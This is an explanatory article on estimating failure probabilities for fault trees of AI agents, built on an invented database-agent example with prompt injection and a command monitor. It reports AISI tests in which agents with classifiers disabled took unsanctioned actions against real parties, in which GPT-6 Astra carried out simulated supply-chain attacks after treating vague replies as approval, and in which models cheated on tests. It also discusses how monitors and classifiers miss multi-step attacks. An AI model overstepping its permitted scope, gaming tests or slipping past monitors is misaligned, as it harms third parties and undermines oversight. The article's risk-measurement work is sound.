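# Estimating failure probabilities for AI agent fault trees without field failure-rate data

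## What a fault tree needs and why AI agents do not supply it

Fault tree analysis is a way to work out how a system could have a particular accident and how probable that accident is. The analyst starts with the accident, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes until reaching those that need no further breakdown, called basic events. Given a probability for each basic event, the analyst can use the logic connecting them to calculate the probability of the top event.

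Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, *Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it on a ballistic missile. The nuclear industry adopted this style of risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave Apollo a very low chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. It returned to the approach only after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

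AI agents are a much newer subject for fault tree analysis. An agent here is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands, reading files or sending messages. Anyone who deploys one has reason to ask how likely it is to do serious damage, and a fault tree seems like a natural way to estimate this. The tree's logic applies to agents without much trouble, but each basic event at the bottom of the tree needs a probability, and nobody has failure records to take it from.

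### Gates, cut sets and their arithmetic

Two kinds of gate do most of the work in a fault tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. For independent events, where the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, the formulas are short:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

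The OR formula multiplies the probabilities that each input event does not occur and subtracts the product from 1. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, so its output has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. That output and another event of probability 0.1 feed an OR gate, whose output has probability 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

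Analysts often add the probabilities instead of using the OR formula. Here the sum would be 0.112, close to the exact result, and the error is always on the cautious side because the sum double-counts cases in which both events occur. The sum becomes inaccurate when the probabilities are larger or more numerous. For example, ten independent causes at 0.1 each sum to 1, while the true probability is 0.65. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise a more exact calculation once the sum passes 0.1.

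Calculating probabilities gate by gate from the bottom up also goes wrong when one basic event appears in two places. Suppose both inputs of an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.01, but the gate's output occurs whenever that event does, so the correct probability is 0.1. To avoid this error, analysts first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if no event can be dropped from it. If the events in a minimal cut set are independent, the set's probability is the product of their probabilities. The probability of the top event is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets.

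Cut sets also show which failures contribute most to the risk. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) works through an industrial safety shutdown whose seven basic events are failures of three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. The tree has seven minimal cut sets, and the probability that the shutdown is unavailable is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. One cut set, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of that probability. An analyst who wanted a more accurate estimate would therefore focus on the valves rather than the relay.

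### A database agent as the running example

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that handles customer support tickets. The agent can run commands on the company's database to look up and correct records. A separate program, the monitor, checks each command before the database executes it. The accident the company fears most is the agent destroying data without authorisation.

| Symbol | Event |
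|---|---|
| T | Top event: the agent destroys data without authorisation |
| A | The agent issues a destructive command unprompted |
| I | The material the agent reads contains text planted by an attacker |
| J | The agent obeys the planted text and issues a destructive command |
| M | The monitor lets the command through |

Data are lost if the agent issues the command, for either reason, and the monitor fails to stop it:

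T = (A or (I and J)) and M

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives two minimal cut sets: {A, M} and {I, J, M}. In the first the agent errs by itself. In the second an attacker leads it astray, which security researchers call prompt injection. M belongs to both, so it can be taken outside the bracket:

P(T) = P(M) × [1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(I) × P(J))]

For small values this is close to P(A)P(M) + P(I)P(J)P(M). J is defined only for tasks in which I has occurred, so P(J) is the conditional probability that the agent obeys planted text given that the text is present. Likewise, P(M) is the probability that the monitor passes a destructive command given that it receives one. Using the same P(M) in both cut sets assumes that the monitor catches destructive commands equally well whatever their origin, and an attacker may be able to make that assumption false.

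The agent handles one million tasks a year. If T had a probability of one in a million per task, the company should expect about one such loss a year, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. Reducing that to one loss in ten years would require a probability of about 10⁻⁷ per task. No single basic event has to be that rare, because the AND gates multiply the probabilities of their inputs. Much of the method's appeal is that an analyst may be able to measure those probabilities even where their product is far too small to observe.

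### Chances per demand and rates per hour

A basic event can carry either of two kinds of number. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails on one occasion when it has to act. A failure rate, usually written λ, is a number of failures per hour of exposure. To put a rate into a fault tree, an analyst must choose a period t and convert:

P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below 0.1

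Stamatelatos and colleagues include a sample of Space Shuttle data with an example. The rate of external leaks at a burst disk, a seal designed to rupture under pressure, is 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which gives a probability of 0.0055 over 217.5 hours.

Many components need both kinds. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (2013) reports that air-operated valves in the nuclear industry have a mean probability of 9.51 × 10⁻⁴ of failing to open or close on demand. The same valves have separate rates, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per hour, for faults that occur over time. An analyst who confused the two would be off by a factor of thousands.

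All four basic events of the database agent are per-demand events. An agent that receives no tickets destroys nothing, however long it runs. Its exposure consists of the tasks it reads and the commands it issues, so a rate such as "one failure per thousand hours" would mean little without the number and nature of the tasks in those hours.

### Where hardware figures come from

Hardware failure rates usually come from counting failures among many near-identical parts whose hours or demands somebody has recorded. *Drive Stats for 2025*, the yearly report of the cloud storage company Backblaze, gives an annualised failure rate of 1.36% for 344,196 hard drives of 30 models. StorageReview, a trade site, reprints the company's tally for one four-terabyte model up to September 2025: 8,723 drives, 16,789,193 drive-days and 260 failures. That is 260 failures in about 46,000 drive-years, or 0.57% a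 year, a rate that can be calculated without a theory of why drives fail.

Nuclear engineers do the same across their industry. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, pool data from US commercial nuclear plants, typically for 2006 to 2020, on equipment from check valves to emergency diesel generators. They give each result as a probability distribution, so that a plant's risk model includes the uncertainty as well as the estimate. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, a 15-year window was recent enough to reflect continuing improvements in plant performance and long enough to provide sufficient data.

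Such a record predicts future failures only if the failure rate stays constant. Reliability engineers describe a part's failure rate over its life with a "bathtub" curve, which starts high because of manufacturing defects, falls to a long flat stretch, then rises as the part wears out. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of breakdowns in AI computing clusters, places most random failures in the flat stretch and most systematic ones at the two ends. The standard assumption of a constant λ limits the analysis to the flat stretch, after early failures have been weeded out and before wear begins.

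Real fleets fit this only partly. Backblaze's lifetime failure rate has stayed around 1.3%, but one 8 TB model, about seven and a half years old, reached 10.29% in the last quarter of 2025. A Toshiba model had reached 16.95% the quarter before, which the company traced to routine firmware work, and then fell back to 4.14%. The Toshiba case is more relevant here because it shows that software work can change a hardware failure rate several-fold within months.

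Hardware analysts do not always have failure records either. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources, from mission data on the component, through data on similar designs and life tests, down to the supplier's figures, databases and standard handbooks. The burst disk in their Shuttle sample is an example from near the bottom of such a list. Its entry records no failures and no hours of exposure, yet it gives the rate to three significant figures. The error factor is 15, so the plausible range runs from a fifteenth of the median to fifteen times the median. Missing data are an old problem in fault tree work, but AI agents are unusual because data are missing for nearly every event that matters and waiting does not solve the problem.

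### Why a new agent has no such record

A learned component does not wear out. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, are the same on the millionth task as on the first. It fails when it meets an input that its training has left it to handle badly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets this out for a learned model in an aircraft. Such a model, once training ends, gives the same response to the same input every time, so each input is either one it always gets right or one it always gets wrong. Chance enters through the inputs. The probability of failure is then the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

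P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so F(x) becomes the probability that the agent fails on x.

Under the formula, an agent's failure probability depends on its inputs as well as on the agent itself. If a company sends the same agent a different mix of tickets, P(x) changes and so does the failure probability. A valve's failure probability also depends on its surroundings, but an engineer can describe those by temperature, pressure and a few other quantities, while the database agent's surroundings consist of everything its customers might write.

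The agent itself also keeps changing. *SoK* (2026), a study of how security products fail formal certification, points out that the version of a learned component changes whenever its weights do, and that evaluators have to discover its characteristic failures because no specification lists them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool in effect means testing a different agent. An accident with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per task should occur about once in ten million tasks, which would take the invented company ten years at one million tasks a year. Developers replace their models within months, so the company would be pooling data from a long series of different components, whereas a nuclear engineer can pool 15 years of data on valves.

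Even completed tasks may leave a poor record of failures. A dead hard drive is easy to count, but an agent, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes, can fail silently where an ordinary program would stop with an error, and the cause may be a bad decision many steps before any visible harm. A log may therefore show no failures only because nobody noticed them.

For a new agent, the first source in the handbook's ranking, mission data on the component, does not exist. An earlier model might count as a "similar design", but nobody knows how similar it is, and Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that the uncertainty from borrowing a figure can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the figure itself. Test runs can stand in for life tests. The developer may have published evaluations, but usually of other tasks with other tools. Hardware engineers can fall back on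 a handbook of failure rates, the lowest-ranked source, but none exists for agents.

Some safety engineers conclude that estimating failure probabilities for AI is a mistake. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, lists fault tree analysis among the hardware techniques that do not suit AI. She argues that these techniques assume random failures with measured rates, whereas software fails systematically, because of design faults that only a design change can remove. She considers assigning random failure rates to software technically infeasible and a distraction from finding the faults. Aviation practice gives her view some support. Pai notes that the prevailing guidance for aircraft software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and instead calls for more rigorous development where the consequences of failure are worse.

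In principle, Pai's formula answers the first half of this objection, because systematic failures have a probability once somebody states the distribution of inputs. Khlaaf seems right about the second half, since an analyst can fill in P(A) without learning why the agent issues destructive commands. However, she argues mostly against failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the failures of individual parts. A fault tree at least represents how failures combine, and much of the danger in the database agent comes from that combination. Her preferred remedy is to define the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. The formula also requires this definition, because there is no P(x) without it.

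Pai himself expects regulators to demand numbers for learned components in aircraft, and he works down from the acceptable failure rate of the whole system. In his example, a system warns pilots when they taxi towards a closed area, and the acceptable limit for loss of the warning is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Using a fault tree and assumptions about a typical flight, he derives a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for the component that detects the signs. The company with the database agent could likewise start from one loss in ten years and divide 10⁻⁷ among A, I, J and M. This would give it a target for each event, but it would still have to show that each target is met for a specified version of the agent, with specified prompts, tools and mix of tasks.

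## Defining a basic event so that it can be measured

A basic event such as "the agent issues a destructive command unprompted" can go in a fault tree but is too vague to measure. Two teams could test the same agent and correctly report probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. To define the probability precisely, an analyst has to specify four things: the demand (one occasion on which the agent must act correctly), the criterion for failure, the operational profile (the distribution of the kinds of demand in actual use) and the conditions, such as the model version, the agent's tools and whether its safeguards are on.

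*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives such a definition for an imaginary customer-support service. The demand is one conversation about a billing dispute, for a stated population of customers and version of the service. A failure is anything of severity three or higher, such as materially incorrect advice or the disclosure of private account details. The conversation can end in an answer, an escalation, abandonment by the customer or a limit on its length, and the definition must specify how to score each ending. Otherwise, two assessors may disagree because they measured different things.

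### The demand and the failure criterion

For the database agent, the natural demand is one task, meaning one ticket from opening to closing, because the company counts its exposure in tickets. The company could also count commands. If the agent issues 20 commands per ticket, a probability of 1 in 10,000 per task is about 1 in 200,000 per command. An analyst would need to convert these figures to the same unit before using them in the same tree.

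The monitor complicates this because it checks one command at a time. Suppose it misses 1% of destructive commands and the agent tries up to twice more when blocked. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of the three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. In a tree calculated per task, M must therefore mean that the monitor passes at least one destructive command during the task, including retries.

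An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, shows how much the unit matters. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test agents' hacking skills. The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

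| What is counted | All seven models | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 (8.2%) | 9 (21%) | 1 (2.9%) |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 (0.16 per run) | 17 (0.40 per run) | 2 (0.06 per run) |

Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, which is not a probability. The probability that a run contains at least one unsanctioned action is 8.2%, about half as large. That figure averages over seven models, five of which took no such action in their combined 44 runs, so it doesn't describe any actual agent. An analyst assessing Mythos 5 would start from 21%.

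The runs were also not fully independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent runs would, so any confidence bound calculated from them should be wider.

A different failure criterion would have changed the result again. AISI counted actions that went beyond the scope of the test. If it had counted only real-world harm, the total would have been zero, because its investigation found none. Assessors could also disagree about what was in scope. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. An assessor who counted only breaches of explicit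 instructions might have reached a lower total than AISI.

In other cyber tests, AISI counted "cheating", which included shortcuts and workarounds as well as explicitly prohibited actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, over four times its 2.9% rate in the July incident. The tasks also differed, so the difference in criteria may not explain the whole gap. Still, an estimate of "the misbehaviour rate of GPT-5.6 Sol" would depend heavily on which test it came from.

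For the database agent, the fault tree determines part of the criterion. M is a separate event, so A must count destructive commands that the agent issues, whether or not the database executes them. If the testers leave the monitor running and count only lost data, they measure A and M together. With P(A) at 1 in 10,000 and P(M) at 3%, they would find a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per task. An analyst who took that figure for P(A) and multiplied it by P(M) again would get 9 × 10⁻⁸. The company would then conclude that it had met its target of 10⁻⁷ when its real risk was thirty times the target.

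The criterion also needs to define "unauthorised". Deleting an account at its owner's request is part of the job, and deleting a temporary table that the agent created is harmless, so neither should count. A workable rule might be that A occurs when the agent issues a command that would remove or overwrite stored data that neither the ticket nor company policy allows it to change. Testers would still meet borderline cases, but they could settle most before seeing the results.

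### Conditions, and the classifier as its own event

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had examined before release, would attack targets outside the permitted scope when told to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action reached a real system (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, this time to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

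GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The 29.2% is a conditional probability. It is the chance of a completed attack given this kind of task, this simulated setting and no classifiers. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, so a fault tree for the deployed model would treat their failure as a separate basic event:

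P(attack succeeds) = P(attack, with classifiers off) × P(classifiers fail to stop it, given such an attack)

With an invented miss rate of 5% for the classifiers on these attacks, the result would be 0.292 × 0.05, or about 1.5% of runs of this kind. AISI's test supplies only the first factor. To measure the second, testers would have to run the classifiers on attacks like Astra's. A miss rate measured on people typing requests for hacking help would not be a safe substitute, because an agent's attack can consist of many steps that each look harmless. The formula also holds only if the agent behaves the same way until a classifier intervenes. If the agent tries another route after being blocked, the second factor has to cover the whole run, just as M has to cover retries.

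AISI similarly cautions in its later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance with them engaged. Such results are still useful because the first factor requires a measurement with the safeguard off, but quoting that measurement as the risk from the product would be a mistake.

The 29.2% also depended on several less visible conditions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The rate might have been lower if a person had answered "no". The wording of the instructions also mattered. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally, Help Net Security reports. AISI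 says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

In the July incident, AISI found that a misconfigured prompt had led agents in a number of runs to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, although some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed. An analyst who reused the 8.2% would therefore be using a figure measured partly under that misconfiguration.

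The company testing the database agent should therefore record, along with the model's name, the items Zhao lists: the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the sampling settings, the sources it can retrieve, the filters, the permissions and the routing of requests. Zhao would also give the scoring rules and the judge their own version numbers, because changing them can alter the measured failure rate even when the service stays the same.

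### The operational profile

All of AISI's September runs asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation. The order of the two models reverses on another set of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags of severity three or higher, about 6 per 10,000 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI similarly concludes from its alignment evaluations that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

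The two tests counted different failures, so the mix of tasks may explain only part of the reversal. Neither test provides a general failure rate for Astra, and a company whose agent answers support tickets could not use either test's result as P(A).

To get a figure for its own agent, the company can sort its tickets into classes and weight each class by how often it occurs:

p = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Here wₖ is the share of tickets in class k, and pₖ is the probability of failure on a ticket from that class. The shares must add up to 1. This is Pai's formula from the previous section with inputs grouped into classes. All the numbers in the table are invented.

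| Class of ticket | Share of tickets | Failures per 100,000 tickets in the class | Contribution per 100,000 tickets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct one record | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Change many records at once | 5% | 150 | 7.5 |
| All tickets | 100% | | 10.0 |

P(A) is 10 in 100,000. Bulk changes make up 5% of the work and cause 75% of the failures. If their share of the work doubled to 10% and lookups fell to 70%, P(A) would rise to 17.4 in 100,000 without any change to the agent. This is one reason estimates can go out of date after release.

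If the company tested equal numbers of tickets from each class and took the plain average, it would get 52 in 100,000, about five times too high. Weighting the results by each class's real share of tickets also prevents this error. The company can then test the classes equally or test bulk changes more heavily, which may be better because most failures occur there.

The company has to know each class's share of the tasks, so the classes should correspond to something in its ticket history. They should also separate tasks with very different chances of failure. Sorting by the number of records a task can touch is more promising than sorting by the customer's time zone, which would be easy but probably useless. Finer classes describe the work better but leave fewer test runs for each.

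Zhao suggests using operational records to estimate the shares of common demands and collecting extra data on rare ones with serious consequences. Where the records don't justify a single figure, he would use a range. If the company knew only that bulk changes made up between 3% and 8% of tickets, and adjusted the share of lookups to match, P(A) would lie between about 7 and 14 in 100,000. That uncertainty is tolerable. Leaving out a whole class of demands is more dangerous, because the formula then omits its failures, and reweighting the other classes cannot recover them.

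Tickets in the same class can also have different failure probabilities. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one language model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Running one test ticket per class a thousand times would therefore give a precise estimate only for that ticket. To estimate pₖ, the company needs many tickets from the class, worded and formatted as its customers write them.

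Researchers worked on a version of this problem before language-model agents existed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs such as camera images. The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, within which every input should have the same correct label. For each cell, the analyst estimates what fraction of operational inputs fall in it and what fraction of those the classifier mislabels. Multiplying the two fractions and summing over all cells gives the probability that the classifier mislabels a random operational input.

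The method's advance was to combine two kinds of evidence that earlier work had kept separate. Operational testing used the profile but did not measure how a model behaved on slight variations of its test inputs. Much of the research on robustness tested whether any such variation could cause an error, but not how often those variations would occur. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and used fault trees to break a target for the whole system into targets for its learned components.

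Their cells are hard to apply to an agent that reads text. A small change in an image's pixel values usually doesn't change the correct label, but changing "delete the duplicate" to "delete the duplicates" adds only one letter and may turn a safe command into a destructive one. Zhao, who was on the Liverpool team, now warns that two inputs don't necessarily make the same demand just because they are numerically close or have similar internal representations in a model.

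He has more recently argued that reliability is a property of a model and its users together. In an evaluation he describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If those scores are shares of correct answers, a user who takes 90% of their questions from the easier set would get wrong answers about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them about 41% of the time. The two users could also disagree about what counts as wrong, which would move their figures further apart. Even a carefully measured P(A) from another company would therefore be only a rough guide for the database agent.

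The same reasoning limits what testers can learn from a list of faults. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Testers may find dozens of ways to make the database agent misbehave, and the company should fix them, but P(A) depends on how often real tickets trigger them.

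Zhao has not tested his framework as a whole, and he says that agents need further modelling because their earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. The framework also works much better for A than for J. Customers do not usually write tickets to defeat the agent, but an attacker can change the planted text in response to the defences, so past frequencies may be a poor guide to the next attack.

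### Correcting for the grader

Somebody or something has to decide whether each run was a failure. This grader may be a person, a program or another language model, and it can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless runs that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the apparent rate q is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

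Suppose the database agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. The apparent rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.00109, or about 11 in 10,000, which is about eleven times the true rate. About ten of every eleven flags are false. The 10% of failures that the grader misses hardly affect the apparent rate.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

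p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.0001, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the false-alarm rate were 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the same observations would imply a true rate of about 0.4 in 10,000. At 0.11%, the formula gives a negative probability. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 5%, even at one standard error, the company would need about 400 false alarms, which would take about 400,000 runs already known to be harmless.

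Having people check every flag is more practical. This is feasible at 11 flags per 10,000 runs, and it removes all the false alarms if the reviewers are accurate. The analyst then divides the confirmed rate by the detector's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 90%, 0.9 confirmed failures per 10,000 runs gives an estimate of 1 failure per 10,000 runs.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires finding failures that nobody has flagged. In this example, the grader misses one failure in every 100,000 runs, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged runs to expect to find one. The company could plant known failures in the test set, but these may be easier to spot than the agent's own failures. Zhao recommends having experts audit a sample from each important group of demands and using the results to calibrate a cheaper model judge. He warns that agreement between several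 judges is not enough, because they may share the same bias.

False alarms matter less when failures are common. If the true rate were 29.2%, the same grader would produce an estimate of about 26%, and almost all of the error would come from missed failures. A grader accurate enough to compare two models on a test like AISI's may therefore be useless for measuring P(A).

After the database agent runs with the monitor off, a program can compare the database with its state before the run and list every record that the agent deleted or overwrote. People would still have to decide which changes the ticket allowed, but they would not have to rely on a language model's reading of the transcript. The company should avoid using the same model as both monitor and grader, because the grader would probably misclassify the same harmful commands as harmless, and the results would then omit the monitor's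 misses.

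## Bounds from test runs with few or no failures

Suppose the company with the database agent tests three of its basic events. For A, it runs the agent on 3,000 separate tickets, sampled in the proportions customers send them, with the monitor off and the database restored before each run. For J, it plants hostile text in 500 other tasks and gives the agent one attempt at each. For M, it sends the monitor 200 destructive commands. All the results are invented.

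| Event | Test | Failures | Observed share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: destructive command unprompted | 3,000 tasks | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| J: agent obeys planted text | 500 single attempts | 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| M: monitor lets the command through | 200 planted commands | 6 | 3.0% | 5.8% |

Event I has no row because the company cannot learn from its own test runs how often attackers will plant text. For the other three events, the observed share of failures can greatly underestimate the failure probability when failures are few. The company can claim with 95% confidence that each failure probability is no higher than the upper bound in the last column.

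### Zero failures in 3,000 tasks

A clean test does not show that P(A) is zero. If the true value were 1 in 10,000, a test of 3,000 tasks would still have a 74% chance of finding nothing. A much higher value, however, would probably have produced at least one failure. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

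(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 tasks this gives 0.0998%, or about 0.10%. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The 95% is a property of the test. If P(A) were above 0.10%, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. The probability that P(A) is below 0.10% also depends on how plausible low values were before the test, so it need not be 95%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, even though people use both to decide whether a system is safe enough.

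The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 90% of them, a test with no confirmed failures bounds the rate of detectable failures at 0.10%, and the bound on P(A) rises to 0.11%. A grader that caught only 10% would raise the bound tenfold.

### Bounds when some runs fail

With k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

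Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k is 0, only one term remains and the formula reduces to the one for a test with no failures. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) calculates the upper bound. The bound is about 5.8% for the monitor's 6 misses in 200 commands, nearly twice the observed share, and about 3.4% for the agent's 10 failures in 500 attempts, 1.7 times the observed share.

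A single failure would have raised the bound on A from 0.10% to 0.16%. To get back to 0.10%, the company would need about 4,700 tasks in total with no second failure. The company must count the first failure even if it looks like a fluke, because the 5% in the formula isn't valid if testers can discard awkward results.

### The point estimate depends on the prior

A fault tree usually needs a best estimate as well as a bound, and after a test with no failures the raw estimate is zero. Entering zero for A would remove the cut set {A, M} from the tree, as though the agent could never issue a destructive command without an attacker's help.

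Bayesian inference avoids the zero. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of P(A) before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. Analysts often choose a prior from the Beta family because the arithmetic is then simple. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a earlier failures and b earlier successes, and after k failures in n runs the average of the posterior is:

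(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, its posterior mean is 1/3,002, or 0.033%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for an analyst with little information, and its posterior mean is 0.5/3,001, or 0.017%. The same test supports an estimate of 0 (the observed failure rate), 0.017% or 0.033%, and the last two differ only because of the prior.

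For M, the three methods give 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.5%, so the choice hardly matters. Six failures are enough to outweigh either prior.

Both priors build in assumptions about how rare failures are. Before any test, the uniform prior assigns a 99.99% probability to the agent having a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 tasks, which few people who had used the agent would believe. Zhao and colleagues object that writing down a complete prior forces assessors to add assumptions they cannot justify, and that those assumptions strongly affect the conclusion when tests produce few or no failures.

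### Taking the worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

An alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose that earlier evidence makes the company 90% confident, before the test, that P(A) is at most 1 in 10,000. It wants to be 95% confident that P(A) is at most 1 in 1,000. After a clean test, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the least favourable value that the belief allows. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n clean tasks:

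0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830 tasks, whereas the zero-failure formula needs 2,995. If the company were only 10% confident beforehand, it would need about 5,700 tasks. The method therefore uses conservative assumptions for anything assessors leave unspecified, but it uses their stated beliefs without adjustment.

| Confidence before testing that P(A) is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tasks needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Bound after 3,000 clean tasks |
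|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 0.035% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 0.18% |
| No prior used | 2,995 | 0.10% |

Zhao and colleagues developed this version for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident of this, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

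These beliefs cannot support a claim stronger than the stated goal, however long the test. In the database example, even a million tasks without a failure would not justify a bound below 1 in 10,000, because the company has not specified how probability is distributed below that value. To claim a lower bound, it would first have to justify a further belief about that range.

An assessor also cannot reuse one worst prior for every question. The worst prior for a bound on P(A) differs from the worst prior for the average of P(A), or for the chance of getting through next year without a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one gives overly optimistic results. A fault tree analyst could easily find a prior that gives a cautious bound, then mistake its average for a cautious point estimate.

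### When one failure rules out a claim for good

The method requires much more testing when failures occur. Suppose the company also states that P(A) cannot be below 1 in 10 million. With 90% prior confidence and one failure, it needs about 10,000 tasks instead of 830 to claim 1 in 1,000. The worst prior now puts the 90% probability at 1 in 10 million, because a failure is least likely there. The lower the company sets this floor, the more testing it needs after a failure, and without a floor no amount is enough.

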